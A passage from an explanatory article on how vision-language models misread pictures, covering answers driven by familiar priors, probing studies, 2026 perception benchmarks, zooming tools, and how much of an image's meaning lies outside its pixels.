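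They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs. In one version, all the pictures from a category got the same wrong label. Cat pictures were labelled "deer", for example, so the features people can see taught the network to call cats deer. It still labelled about 44% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, and only the faint patterns could have taught it the right labels. Normal training gives about 95%, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of that comes from such patterns.

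High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network understands pictures the way people do. The network in this experiment had learned something true about photographs of deer, but a person who points out a deer means an animal with legs and a head, which would still be a deer without the faint pattern. A better test is whether the answer changes when the depicted thing changes and stays the same when only something irrelevant changes. As with invariance, what counts as irrelevant depends on the purpose.

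### Altered animals and logos

Vision-language models can also answer from a language prior, which is how likely each answer is given the question's wording and the model's general knowledge, before it uses the image. For example, a model can answer "four" to the question "How many legs does a dog have?" without a picture.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, changed one familiar detail in each picture, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or an Adidas shoe a fourth stripe. They then asked neutral questions such as how many legs the animal had. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual fact. GPT-5 did better, as did Moondream-2B, a very small model trained to count:

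| Altered subject | Five models, average | GPT-5 | Moondream-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1% | 4.8% | 74.4% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 25.8% | 55.0% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 84.7% | 35.1% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Optical illusions (yes or no) | 50.9% | 48.5% | 49.8% |
| Odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.4% | 18.2% | 0.0% |

Moondream-2B's result on animals shows that the extra legs are clear enough in the pictures for a model to count. Its other results show that training a model to count doesn't solve the whole problem.

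An instruction to answer only from what was visible raised the five models' average accuracy by 1.87 percentage points. Removing the background raised it by 21.09 points, to 38.14%. The background probably helps a model recognise the familiar subject, which then prompts the usual answer. But general knowledge can't explain the results for the patterned grids, because Vo, Dang and colleagues had invented the patterns. More than half of the wrong answers on those grids followed the surrounding cells.

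Training may also do little to make a model use the picture. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a robot-control model that never learned to use a visual tag, although the tag identified the task in every training picture. The written instruction already identified the task, so using the tag would not have improved the model's results.

### Results on newer models

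Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, repeated the test with 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of one part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Models and people chose from four possible counts:

| Viewer | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
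| 16 models, average | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The human figures are majority votes of 25 people per picture, which hide individual mistakes. Even so, the models' drop of 42 points is large, and poor counting explains little of it, because 39.1% of their answers on the altered pictures gave the usual count and only 11.4% gave some other wrong count. Models wrongly gave the usual count about two thirds of the time when a part had been removed, compared with 22% to 36% when parts had been added.

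Without a list of options, the 16 models still averaged 46.8% on altered pictures. That is well above the 17% average from 2025, but the newer test has no optical illusions or patterned grids, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the results hardly changed, so the wording wasn't what triggered the usual answer. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points. A warning that some pictures had been altered raised it by the same amount.

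They switched off step-by-step reasoning for the main test. Switching it on for four open models added 3.8 points on average, but they didn't try this with GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5, which might benefit more.

### Information that goes unused

A model that says a five-legged animal has four legs may have lost the information about the fifth leg when it processed the image, or it may have kept that information but not used it. To find out which, Vo, Dang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of a small open model's image network. The classifier told four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.71%, about the same as guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

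This evidence is weaker if software added the fifth legs, because the classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead of the legs. That would itself be a shortcut.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, avoided this problem by redrawing the pictures from the numbers that represented them in the last layer of three small models. The separate network that redrew them was trained only on ordinary photographs, so it had no examples of five-legged animals to copy. Two people then counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 93.4% of cases for one model and 97.8% for the other two, although the models had answered almost none of the questions correctly. The last layer still contained the information about the altered legs, but the models failed to use it.

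In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave six models the same unusual fact as either a picture or a sentence. When told to rely on this evidence, the models did so 73.9% of the time for sentences but 45.7% for pictures. When told to ignore it, they succeeded about 69% of the time with both. A sentence is easier to use because it states the fact outright, so the comparison exaggerates the difficulty of using pictures.

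The models could also rely on a picture too much. When asked to ignore a picture of a watermelon with a red rind and give the usual colour, one answered "red". Li and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal numbers that controlled how much they relied on the picture. Shifting the numbers along it raised the share of examples on which a model could both follow the picture and ignore it when asked from 14.7% to 37.7%. This makes it more plausible that the trouble lies in how models use the image. But all six models were small, and the tests covered only coarse properties such as colour, size and number, not the fine detail that image networks often discard.

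### Recognising something without knowing about it

Many questions about pictures ask for a fact that isn't visible, such as where an insect is native. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separated the causes of wrong answers in four open models with a sequence of checks:

1. **Recognition:** The model has to say yes when asked if the picture shows, for example, a pale tussock moth, and no to three wrong names.
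2. **Original question:** If it passes, it has to answer the question about "this insect".
3. **Named question:** If it fails, it gets the question again with the insect's name included.

The table gives the range across the four models:

| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Not recognised | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Recognised, but answered only once named | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
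| Recognised, but not answered even when named | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |

The most common problem was a missing fact. The middle row shows a different failure. The model recognises an actor in a photograph and can give the actor's year of birth when the question includes the name, but not when the question uses the photograph instead.

The recognition check was rather easy, because the wrong names came from randomly chosen species of the same broad type. A model might tell a pale tussock moth from a random beetle but not from a similar moth, so some errors counted as missing knowledge may be failures of recognition.

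### Don't people rely on context too?

People also use expectations, as when they name a footballer more accurately on a pitch than in a church. This is sensible when the picture is unclear. The standard rule for combining two uncertain sources gives each a weight in proportion to its reliability, 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of its error:

estimate = (a/σₐ² + b/σ_b²) / (1/σₐ² + 1/σ_b²)

Suppose a photograph suggests that a fish is 10 centimetres long, with a typical error of 1, and a caption suggests 14, with a typical error of 2. The photograph gets 80% of the weight, and the best estimate is 10.8 centimetres. If fog increases the photograph's error to 2, both sources get equal weight, and the estimate becomes 12.

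Xie and Alanwar tested how closely six vision-language models follow this rule by giving them pictures and text that disagreed. The models shifted towards the more reliable source, but only 11% to 82% as much as the rule requires, and in many answers they simply copied the text.

Using context is a problem only when the picture clearly shows something else, and here people and models differ. In *CounterCount*, people's accuracy stayed almost the same, at 97.8%, when they were warned about altered pictures, because they had already been counting what was there. People do make similar mistakes when rushed. On the altered pictures of Vo, Dang and colleagues, they scored between about 45% and 96% under time limits, though they could count animals' legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

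### Making a correct answer informative

Three kinds of control test help to establish whether an answer depends on the right part of a picture:

| Change | If the model uses what the question is about | If it relies on a prior or shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Accuracy falls to guessing | Answers from a language prior survive |
| Alter the fact in question | The answer changes | The usual answer remains |
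| Keep the object, change the background | The answer stays the same | The answer may change |

If a model answers 70% of questions correctly with the pictures and 50% without them, the pictures add only 20 points. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues discarded every question that any of their four models could answer correctly with a blank white image. This makes the remaining correct answers more informative, but it also makes the test harder than everyday use. Removing the image can't expose a shortcut inside it, such as traces of the hospital in an image of the lungs, because that removes the shortcut too.

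Changing one fact in the picture is a stricter test, provided that people can see the change. As with the visual anagrams, a pair should count only if the model gets both versions right, so that a model that always gives the usual answer scores zero.

A test that changes the background of a photograph should keep the object and its size the same. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) warns that simply comparing accuracy on photographs with typical and unusual backgrounds can mislead. A model may do worse on the unusual ones because it confuses two similar species.

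These controls work best when researchers already suspect a particular shortcut. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a way to search for unsuspected ones. One model writes a caption for each image, and another extracts the objects, descriptions and settings that the caption mentions. The method then checks which of these are linked to the tested model's answers, and might find an unexpected link to brick walls, for example. But it can find only what a caption mentions, so it would probably miss the traces of a hospital in an X-ray and the faint patterns from which a network learned to recognise deer.

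## What do the best models of 2026 still get wrong?

The models that said a five-legged dog had four legs make few mistakes about ordinary dogs. By late 2026, the leading vision-language models can name the objects in most photographs, describe the scene, read the signs in it and answer most questions people might ask about a holiday picture. They can also answer college-level questions about pictures. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 92.8% for Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU, a set of such questions from 30 subjects.

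Models can now manage some tasks that defeated them in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks a test in which a model has to find the assembly mistake in a photograph of IKEA furniture, such as a bracket facing the wrong way. Besides recognising the furniture, the model has to work out its three-dimensional structure from a flat picture and compare it with the correct design. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), the best result rose from 28% in November 2025 to about 80% in September 2026. The top-scoring model is still too slow to guide someone during the assembly.

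Models can also read many scientific images. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer each of 161 questions about such images three times, and a question counts as solved only if all three answers are right. For one question, the model has to find a faint protein spot among many others and work out its molecular weight by comparing it with a scale at the side. In early November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. If one right answer out of three were enough, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra would each have solved about three quarters of the questions, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was right all three times on only 45%.

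Researchers can still find questions that almost any adult can answer but the best models can't. In 2026 they have collected several sets of such questions, using quite different methods.

### Puzzles for children

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues published BabyVision, a set of 388 questions about pictures. The tasks include following a line through a tangle, matching a figure to its shadow, and counting the blocks in a stack where some are hidden. Chen's team chose about 100 typical pictures from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then searched the web for similar ones. They made the questions from some 4,000 candidates, leaving out pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on every answer.

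Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On the stacked blocks, the adults were always right and the best model was right 20.5% of the time. Models did better on patterns whose rule can be stated in words, such as a rotation by the same amount at each step.

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than the average three-year-old but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. This comparison is rough, since all the children came from one school and each question was worth five percentage points.

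### What a scene implies

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published in October by the companies Scale AI and Elorian, tests whether models can work out what a picture or video implies but doesn't show. A model might have to judge whether a car would fit into a gap, what happened just before the photograph, or why a man stopped running after a bus. Writers produced 3,466 questions, of which 522 remained after three rounds of review. Reviewers rejected a question if an enlarged crop of the picture would give away the answer, if it needed specialist knowledge, or if they disagreed about the answer.

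Twenty people answered in their own words and got 93.1% right. Even on the 63 questions they were unsure about, they were right 85.7% of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, GPT-6.1 Sol 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 44.6%. Questions about people's intentions, roles and manners were the hardest. Across 25 models, the average score was 24.4% on these questions and 34.1% on the others. Newer models are improving quickly. Claude Opus rose from 23.5% in version 4.8 to 30.5% in version 5 and 44.6% in version 5.5.

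When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score dropped to 6.6%, so answering from the text alone can't account for much of its original result. Without them, it answered only four of the 522 questions correctly on all three tries, and many of the questions it sometimes got right had only two possible answers. However, the instructions for this test told the model not to guess, and a model that always picked one side of a two-way question would have scored higher.

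### Questions that three people found easy

HumanSightBench, from ByteDance, is the largest of these collections, with 2,876 questions about letters, charts, shapes, colours, directions and numbers of objects. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept a question only if three adults, who could zoom in, independently answered it correctly within 60 seconds. They also removed questions that someone could answer without the picture and, finally, those that models had already mastered.

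GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 65.6%, followed by Qwen 3.8 Max with 63.9%. A question counted as solved if any of three tries was right. GPT-6 Astra solved 82.5% of the questions about charts and shapes, but only 27.5% of those about counting, which was still the best counting result among the eight models.

| Benchmark | Questions | People | Best model tested | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
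| BabyVision | 388 | 94.1% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 49.7% | Average of three tries |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 522 | 93.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 53.6% | Average of three tries |
| HumanSightBench | 2,876 | No overall score | GPT-6 Astra, 65.6% | Any of three tries |

The BabyVision scores come from models of late 2025, and HumanSightBench gives some idea of how much models have improved since. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the best open model in the BabyVision test, scored 32.4% on HumanSightBench, about half of GPT-6 Astra's result. In tracing lines, which is also a BabyVision task, it solved 32% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra solved 84%. There were only 25 line questions, but it seems likely that today's best models would do much better on BabyVision than the models it tested.

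### Two questions from start to finish

One picture in Humanity's Sixth Sense shows a long shelf of law journals. The question is whether two more white volumes of the *Brooklyn Law Review* would fit in front of a light blue book, before the separator. A person notices that some books are leaning and that there is free space between the white and orange books and next to the separator. Standing the books upright and pushing them to the left would leave plenty of room, so the answer is yes.

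GPT-6 Astra answered no, because the light blue book was almost touching the separator. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 also answered no, and that all three models did so on all three tries. GPT-6 Astra's explanation mentions only the space beside the separator, not the gap further along. People shelving a book push the others along without thinking about it, and the reviewers evidently took this for granted. One could still defend GPT-6 Astra's answer, since the question doesn't mention moving the other books.

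The other example, from HumanSightBench, needs no such assumption. A jagged speech bubble in the bottom-left corner of a picture contains the letters "cirto". They don't form a word, but the task is only to give the text in the bubble. A person who reads it letter by letter finds a "c" at the start and an "i" before the "r".

GPT-6 Astra, Qwen 3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 and ByteDance's Seed-Evolving all answered "grito", the Spanish word for a shout, on every try. It is a sensible guess for a jagged bubble and has nearly the same letters as the actual text. Twelve identical mistakes are unlikely to be random misreadings, so learned associations probably played a part, as they did with the altered animals and logos. The answers alone don't show whether the models registered the letters and then corrected them, or never registered them clearly.

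### Why these scores are not everyday error rates

Removing the questions that models find easy lowers a model's score without changing the model. Suppose a model correctly answers 950 of 1,000 everyday questions. If researchers remove 900 of those 950 because models always get them right, the model answers 50 of the remaining 100, and its score drops from 95% to 50%. Su and colleagues don't specify which models they used for this step or how many questions it removed, so readers can't calculate an ordinary error rate from the 65.6% figure. Their choice of models may also have affected the ranking.

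Humanity's Sixth Sense did not filter its questions by how models performed, but its rules had a similar effect. They excluded any question that a close look would settle, which includes most of what people ask about photographs. Reviewers also discarded every question on which they disagreed, which raised the human scores because other people naturally find the remaining questions easy.

For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students in October 2025 for questions that looked easy but that the leading models of the time got wrong. They later tested many models on the 43 questions with pictures. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were already available when the students wrote the questions, got 37.8% and 36.0% right. A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a failure that a student saw once didn't always recur. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 66.9% right. Some of that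 rise is real progress, and some may come from choosing questions that the older models had failed. There was no human score for comparison.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 65.6% on HumanSightBench counts a question as solved if at least one of three tries is right, so its average accuracy could be anywhere from about 22% to 65.6%. The score also depends heavily on the mix of questions, since text, charts and shapes make up 70.9% of the set and counting makes up less than 5%.

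At least one question seems harder than Su and colleagues' rules allow. It asks how many rings have exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. To finish within 60 seconds, a reviewer would have had to find and count nearly two matching rings per second. The rules exclude questions that need extensive counting by hand, so it's hard to see how this one passed. The models did poorly, with answers ranging from 16 to 171, but many people would get it wrong too.

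None of these papers tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and Gemini 4 appears only in the test on scientific images. Scores have been rising fast, so the best models of December 2026 may already score higher than the table shows.

### What kinds of mistakes the models make

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by their main cause. They attributed 53% to perception, meaning that the model misread something visible, such as the size of an object or the direction a person was facing. In another 41%, the model failed to infer something that the scene only implied. In 5%, the model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

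This suggests that better logic alone wouldn't help much. But the line between the two large groups is blurred. The most common single cause, missing the decisive cue, accounted for 21% of all failures, and Guo and colleagues counted it under inference. For example, when asked what would have to happen before a robot could move by itself, GPT-6 Sol answered that it needed power and a program, although the robot was plainly lying upside down with its wheels in the air. If all missed cues counted as perception, the split would be about 75% to 20%.

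Another model, Claude Opus 5, sorted the mistakes using the question, the correct answer and the wrong answer. This information is enough to describe a mistake, for example that the tested model got a direction wrong, but not to tell whether the image network lost the direction, the language model failed to use it, or the error arose in the written reasoning. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change what the tested model receives or how it works.

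### Does the image network lose the detail?

The image network may discard detail before the language model receives anything. Chen and colleagues suspect this happens in BabyVision's questions about nearly identical figures. Asked to find two that were exactly the same, the best model was right 26.5% of the time and adults 80%. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, leading models described the taut chains of a horse-drawn plough as slack. Neither result proves that the detail was lost in the embeddings, though a slight curve could plausibly disappear there.

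Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, tested this more directly by giving models the same puzzles as pictures and as text. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until they stand on marked squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. The models made up to three moves at a time and then received the updated board. The text contained the same information as the picture, so any difference between the two results comes from having to read the picture:

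| Model | Solved from pictures | Solved from text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-6.1 | 81.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 5.8% | 32.4% |

The two leading models lost little or nothing, so their image networks are good enough for clean drawings of this kind. The small open model lost most of its ability. Zhang and colleagues then retrained only its vision module, using questions about what was on a board and where. The retrained model solved 20.4% of the Sokoban puzzles from pictures. In a maze game that hadn't been part of the training, its success rate at planning the whole route in one answer rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. Because only the vision module changed, this is strong evidence that the module had been limiting the model's performance.

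But even this model's main problem was counting rows and columns, not missing detail. Before the retraining, it gave the correct row and column of a marked square only 23.3% of the time, but 75.4% of the time when numbers were printed along the edges of the board. The square was visible in both cases. This fits the earlier finding that small models' last layers still contained the altered number of legs when their answers were wrong. Lost detail is a real problem in some models, but a wrong answer about a detail doesn't show that the detail was lost.

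### Which property belongs to which object?

Another proposed cause is poor attribute binding. A picture of a red cube and a blue ball has the same colours and the same shapes as a picture of a blue cube and a red ball. To tell them apart, a program has to connect each colour with the right shape. Simply adding up what is in the picture doesn't achieve this. Suppose red is +1 and blue is −1, and likewise cube is +1 and ball is −1:

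| Picture | Sum of colours | Sum of shapes | Sum of colour × shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue ball | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue cube, red ball | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The separate sums are identical, and only the products differ. Similarly, a linear classifier needed the product of two pixels to detect an edge. Training on captions may do little to make a network calculate these products, since the words "cube" and "ball" are usually enough to pick the right caption.

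Models such as LLaVA pass on a separate embedding for each patch of the picture, so information about which colour is where need not be lost by adding the patches together. The language model still has to combine this information, and there is some evidence that it makes mistakes in doing so. In Blind-Spots-Bench, the strongest models were right only 41.7% of the time on questions about attributes and patterns, or 10 out of 24 answers (six questions with four tries at each). In HumanSightBench, the best result was 69.2% on 156 questions about colour.

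Neither result isolates binding, because a model can also fail such questions by misjudging a shade or misunderstanding a pattern. The eleven causes that Guo and colleagues used don't include binding. A convincing test would use pairs of pictures with swapped properties, scored like the visual anagrams. Binding is a plausible source of errors in the leading models of 2026, but there is little evidence for it.

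### Turned into words too early?

Chen and colleagues favour a more general explanation, which they call the verbalisation bottleneck. If a model converts an image to words before it has finished comparing shapes, it may lose the differences that matter, because some visual details are hard to describe. A person can see at a glance whether a jigsaw piece fits a gap, but would struggle to describe its outline well enough for someone on the phone to pick it out.

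The models' written reasoning often goes wrong as it did in one BabyVision puzzle, where three tangled lines lead from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro Preview described the line from a plastic cup as going left, curving down and running along the bottom to the green bin, but it led to the blue one. The model had switched to another line at a crossing, where "goes down" described both. A person can follow the line without describing it. *VLMs Need Words* also suggests that models rely on verbal descriptions, since it found that they use visual information better when they can name it.

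One way to test the idea is to let models answer without words. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions so that image generators could draw the solution on the picture, for example by tracing the path through a maze. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%. All three generators scored 0% on mazes and tangled lines, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview had solved 30% of the mazes in words. Drawing therefore didn't remove the difficulty. This is only mild evidence against the explanation, though, because the generators are different models and may have been weaker in other ways.

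More reasoning in words doesn't generally lower accuracy. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose by about 8 to 16 points in each of the four subject areas when Guo and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained much less, and lost a point in one area. On questions about what had happened before the picture, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 14 points between two of the higher settings, but there were only 50 such questions.

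A stricter test takes the picture away and leaves only a description. Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, did this with physics and geometry problems that came with diagrams. In one version, the model described the diagram before it knew the question, and then had to solve the problem from its own description. In another, it received a description written by a person. Two of the five models show how differently this can turn out:

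| Model and subject | Diagram | Model's own description | Human description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, physics | 44.0% | 55.9% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, geometry | 65.0% | 71.4% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, physics | 27.0% | 26.2% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, geometry | 30.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with its own descriptions, and Qwen2.5-VL lost only a few points, so putting the picture into words too early was probably not the main problem here. In geometry, Qwen2.5-VL gained a lot from human descriptions, which shows that it could solve many of the problems once it had the facts it had failed to get from the diagram. In physics, human descriptions made almost no difference, so its reasoning or knowledge was probably the limit.

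These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the diagrams are easy to describe in words. A sentence can capture most of a triangle with labelled corners and angles, but much less of a jigsaw piece's outline. The results are therefore evidence against the bottleneck as a general explanation, but it could still explain errors on tangled lines, irregular outlines and hidden blocks, where Chen and colleagues found it.

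### Does it help to zoom in?

If models overlook things, letting them look again should help. Guo and colleagues tested this on 388 of their questions by running models inside Claude Code and Codex, programs in which a model can write and run code to crop and enlarge a picture or extract single frames from a video.

| Model | Program | Single answer | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% |
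| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% |

Claude Opus 5, for example, first named the wrong winner of a rugby match because it assumed that a kneeling player in white had lost. With tools, it went through the seconds after the final whistle at up to eight frames per second, enlarged the players and noticed that several in white were raising their arms. It took 121 steps to find what a viewer would normally notice while watching the clip. The gains from tools are surprisingly large, given that reviewers had excluded any question that an enlarged crop would settle. Apparently the models often failed to find the relevant spot at first, even though people didn't need the enlargement.

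Inspecting an image more doesn't always lead to a better answer. In the test on scientific images, GPT-6 Astra found the molecular weight of a protein spot after enlarging the picture once. Grok 4.7 looked at 20 versions of the picture, with grids and reference lines, and got it wrong. Artificial Analysis suggests that Grok measured the position of the printed label instead of the faint spot beside it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had nearly the same overall score, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often.

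Tools also did almost nothing to reduce errors about depth, which were common. When asked whether the "T" of a Wal-Mart sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down, GPT-6 Astra answered yes, because the two were in line in the photograph. But objects that line up in a photograph can be at different distances from the camera, and enlarging the photograph adds no information about depth. Across the four combinations in the table, tools reduced most other kinds of perception and inference errors by 19% to 37%, while the number of depth errors went from 102 to 101.

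In one case, Claude Opus 5 got a question wrong with tools that it had got right without them. The question was where a hanging light bulb would land, relative to a bald man, if it fell. The model had correctly answered three times that it would land behind him. With tools, it measured the positions of the bulb and the head to the pixel, drew a vertical line down the picture, and concluded that the bulb would hit his head. It noted that a bulb half a metre further back would miss him, but rejected this possibility because it thought the bulb was lighting his forehead. According to the reference answer, the light fell only on the top of his head, so a person could tell that the bulb was behind him.

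## How much of an image's meaning lies outside the image?

The model misjudged the light on the bald man's head, but that light was visible in the picture. People also understand many things from a photograph that aren't visible in it.

### A foot on the scale

In 2010, a White House photographer caught Barack Obama, then the US president, pressing his toe on a scale while a man in front of him weighed himself. The computer vision researcher Andrej Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, listed what a viewer has to know to find this funny. The table condenses his list and marks what the picture shows:

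| What the viewer has to know | Visible? | What the viewer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the people are reflections | Yes | How mirrors work |
| Obama's foot is on the scale | Yes | A sense of depth |
| The man in front is weighing himself | Partly, from his pose and a few white pixels | How people use a scale |
| He hasn't noticed the foot | Partly, from the way he is facing | What a person can see and feel from there |
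| The others are laughing at what will happen next | Partly, from their faces | What they know and he doesn't |
| The culprit is the president | Partly, from his face and suit | His name, his office and how presidents usually behave |
| The foot makes the reading too high | No | How a scale works |
| The reading will confuse him | No | How people feel about their weight |

The last two rows have no support in the pixels, yet the joke depends on both. A scale converts the total force on it to kilograms:

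reading = m + F / g

Here m is the man's mass, F is the force of Obama's foot on the scale, and g is the strength of gravity, about 9.8 newtons per kilogram. If the man's mass is 90 kilograms and the foot presses with 50 newtons, the scale shows about 95 kilograms. Viewers need to know only that pressing on the scale raises the reading. A photograph doesn't show force, so nobody can tell from this one how wrong the reading was.

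Karpathy could laugh at the joke without knowing where the picture was taken or who was on the scale. He thought the people were in a hallway. According to the caption in Eversberg (2024), *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, they were in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas in Austin, and the man on the scale was Marvin Nicholson, Obama's trip director. Someone looking for pictures of Nicholson would need that identification.

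Karpathy doubted that more data and better training methods would be enough for a computer to understand such a scene. He suspected that it would also need a body and years of experience acting in the world. That view now looks too strong, because models have learned from text how scales work and what presidents do, and GPT-6 Astra answered more than half of the questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense about what a scene implies. But it scored far below people, so experience may supply something that text and pictures don't.

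The photograph is no longer a good test. Karpathy's post explains the joke step by step and has been on the web since 2012, so a model could repeat the explanation without getting it from the picture. A more informative test would be to move the foot off the scale with editing software and ask the model whether the scale's reading would be correct. A model that relied on the famous explanation would probably still describe the prank, just as models gave the usual number of legs for altered animals.

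### What people ask picture libraries for

Art historians and librarians studied these layers of meaning long before computers could process photographs. In *Towards a Comprehensive Survey of the Semantic Gap in Visual Image Retrieval*, Enser and Sandom (2003) use two terms from the study of signs, "denotation" for what an image presents and "connotations" for what it brings to mind. Viewers draw connotations from their own experience, their culture and their society's shared memory. The photograph of Obama denotes men in suits and a foot on a scale. Its connotations might include friendship, mischief or a president who doesn't mind looking silly.

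For searching, Enser and Sandom divide the content of an image more finely:

| Content | What it requires | The Obama photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Seeing, with almost no interpretation | Men, suits, a white object on the floor |
| Generic interpretive | General knowledge | Colleagues playing a prank |
| Specific interpretive | Knowledge of particular names | Obama, Nicholson, Austin, 9 August 2010 |

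Someone who has never heard of Obama can see his face but can't name him. Enser and Sandom conclude that identifying a particular person depends on already knowing a name for them. A viewer who has that knowledge needs very little from the picture, and can recognise President Bush even in a cartoon that distorts his features.

Names matter because users ask for them. Enser and Sandom cite six publications on requests to photograph and film collections, which found that people often wanted particular objects, places, events or people, as in the earlier request for Stirling Moss at Brands Hatch. A program can learn famous faces and landmarks from other photographs with captions. But the pixels don't show that Obama stood on the scale on 9 August rather than 10 August, whereas a photographer can write down the date in a few seconds.

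These findings apply to general photographs and film. Enser and Sandom point out that researchers had studied requests for specialised images, such as X-rays and maps, even less. The balance between meaning inside and outside the image may well be different for these. An underground map has a single correct reading, which depends on its symbols and how they connect. Surgeons and art historians both use X-rays, but they look for different things in them. Shapes are little help in finding pictures of suffering or happiness, and colours perhaps some, so the search will probably depend on words that somebody has attached to the pictures.

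### Where viewers agree

*Seeing the Intangible* (Martinez Pandiani and Presutti, 2024) sorts high-level meanings, such as suffering and happiness, into four groups. The first covers actions, events and relations, such as a man holding a cup, which viewers often agree about. The second covers emotions, and the third covers aesthetic qualities, such as atmosphere. The fourth covers symbols, values and the overall point of an image, which are among the most subjective meanings and depend heavily on culture. In the Obama photograph, nearly everyone would agree that a foot is on the scale, but fewer would agree on whether the prank was charming or undignified.

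Martinez Pandiani and Presutti derived these groups from seven earlier works in fields such as art history and image retrieval, not from an experiment with viewers. The contrast between the two ends is plausible, but the grouping doesn't show how much viewers agree at any point.

Disagreement among viewers limits how often a program can match their answers. Suppose ten people describe a photograph of a lone sailing boat, and six choose "freedom" while four choose "loneliness". A program that has only the photograph, and always gives the same answer for it, can match at most six of them. The program could learn to report, correctly, that viewers are divided, but it still couldn't tell which word a particular person would choose.

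### What monkeys can learn by looking

Monkeys have eyes and visual brain areas much like people's, but no human language or culture, so any sorting rule they can learn probably doesn't depend on either. Wang's *Visual Categorization* describes a 2026 *eLife* study in which Gouki Okazawa and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested monkeys on more than ten rules for sorting pictures, over about 315,000 trials.

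Three rhesus monkeys used touchscreens attached to their cages. In each trial, a monkey dragged a picture to one of two grey boxes and got juice if it chose the correct one. The monkeys had to work out the rule from these rewards. They began with 96 grey pictures of animate or inanimate things and reached about 90% accuracy within four to six days.

Then they saw new pictures, which matter more than the training pictures because the same training examples can fit several rules. In Wang's example, one box has a flamingo and the other has a tuna. The rule could be "bird or fish" or "flies or swims", and only a new animal, such as a penguin, shows which one the learner has adopted.

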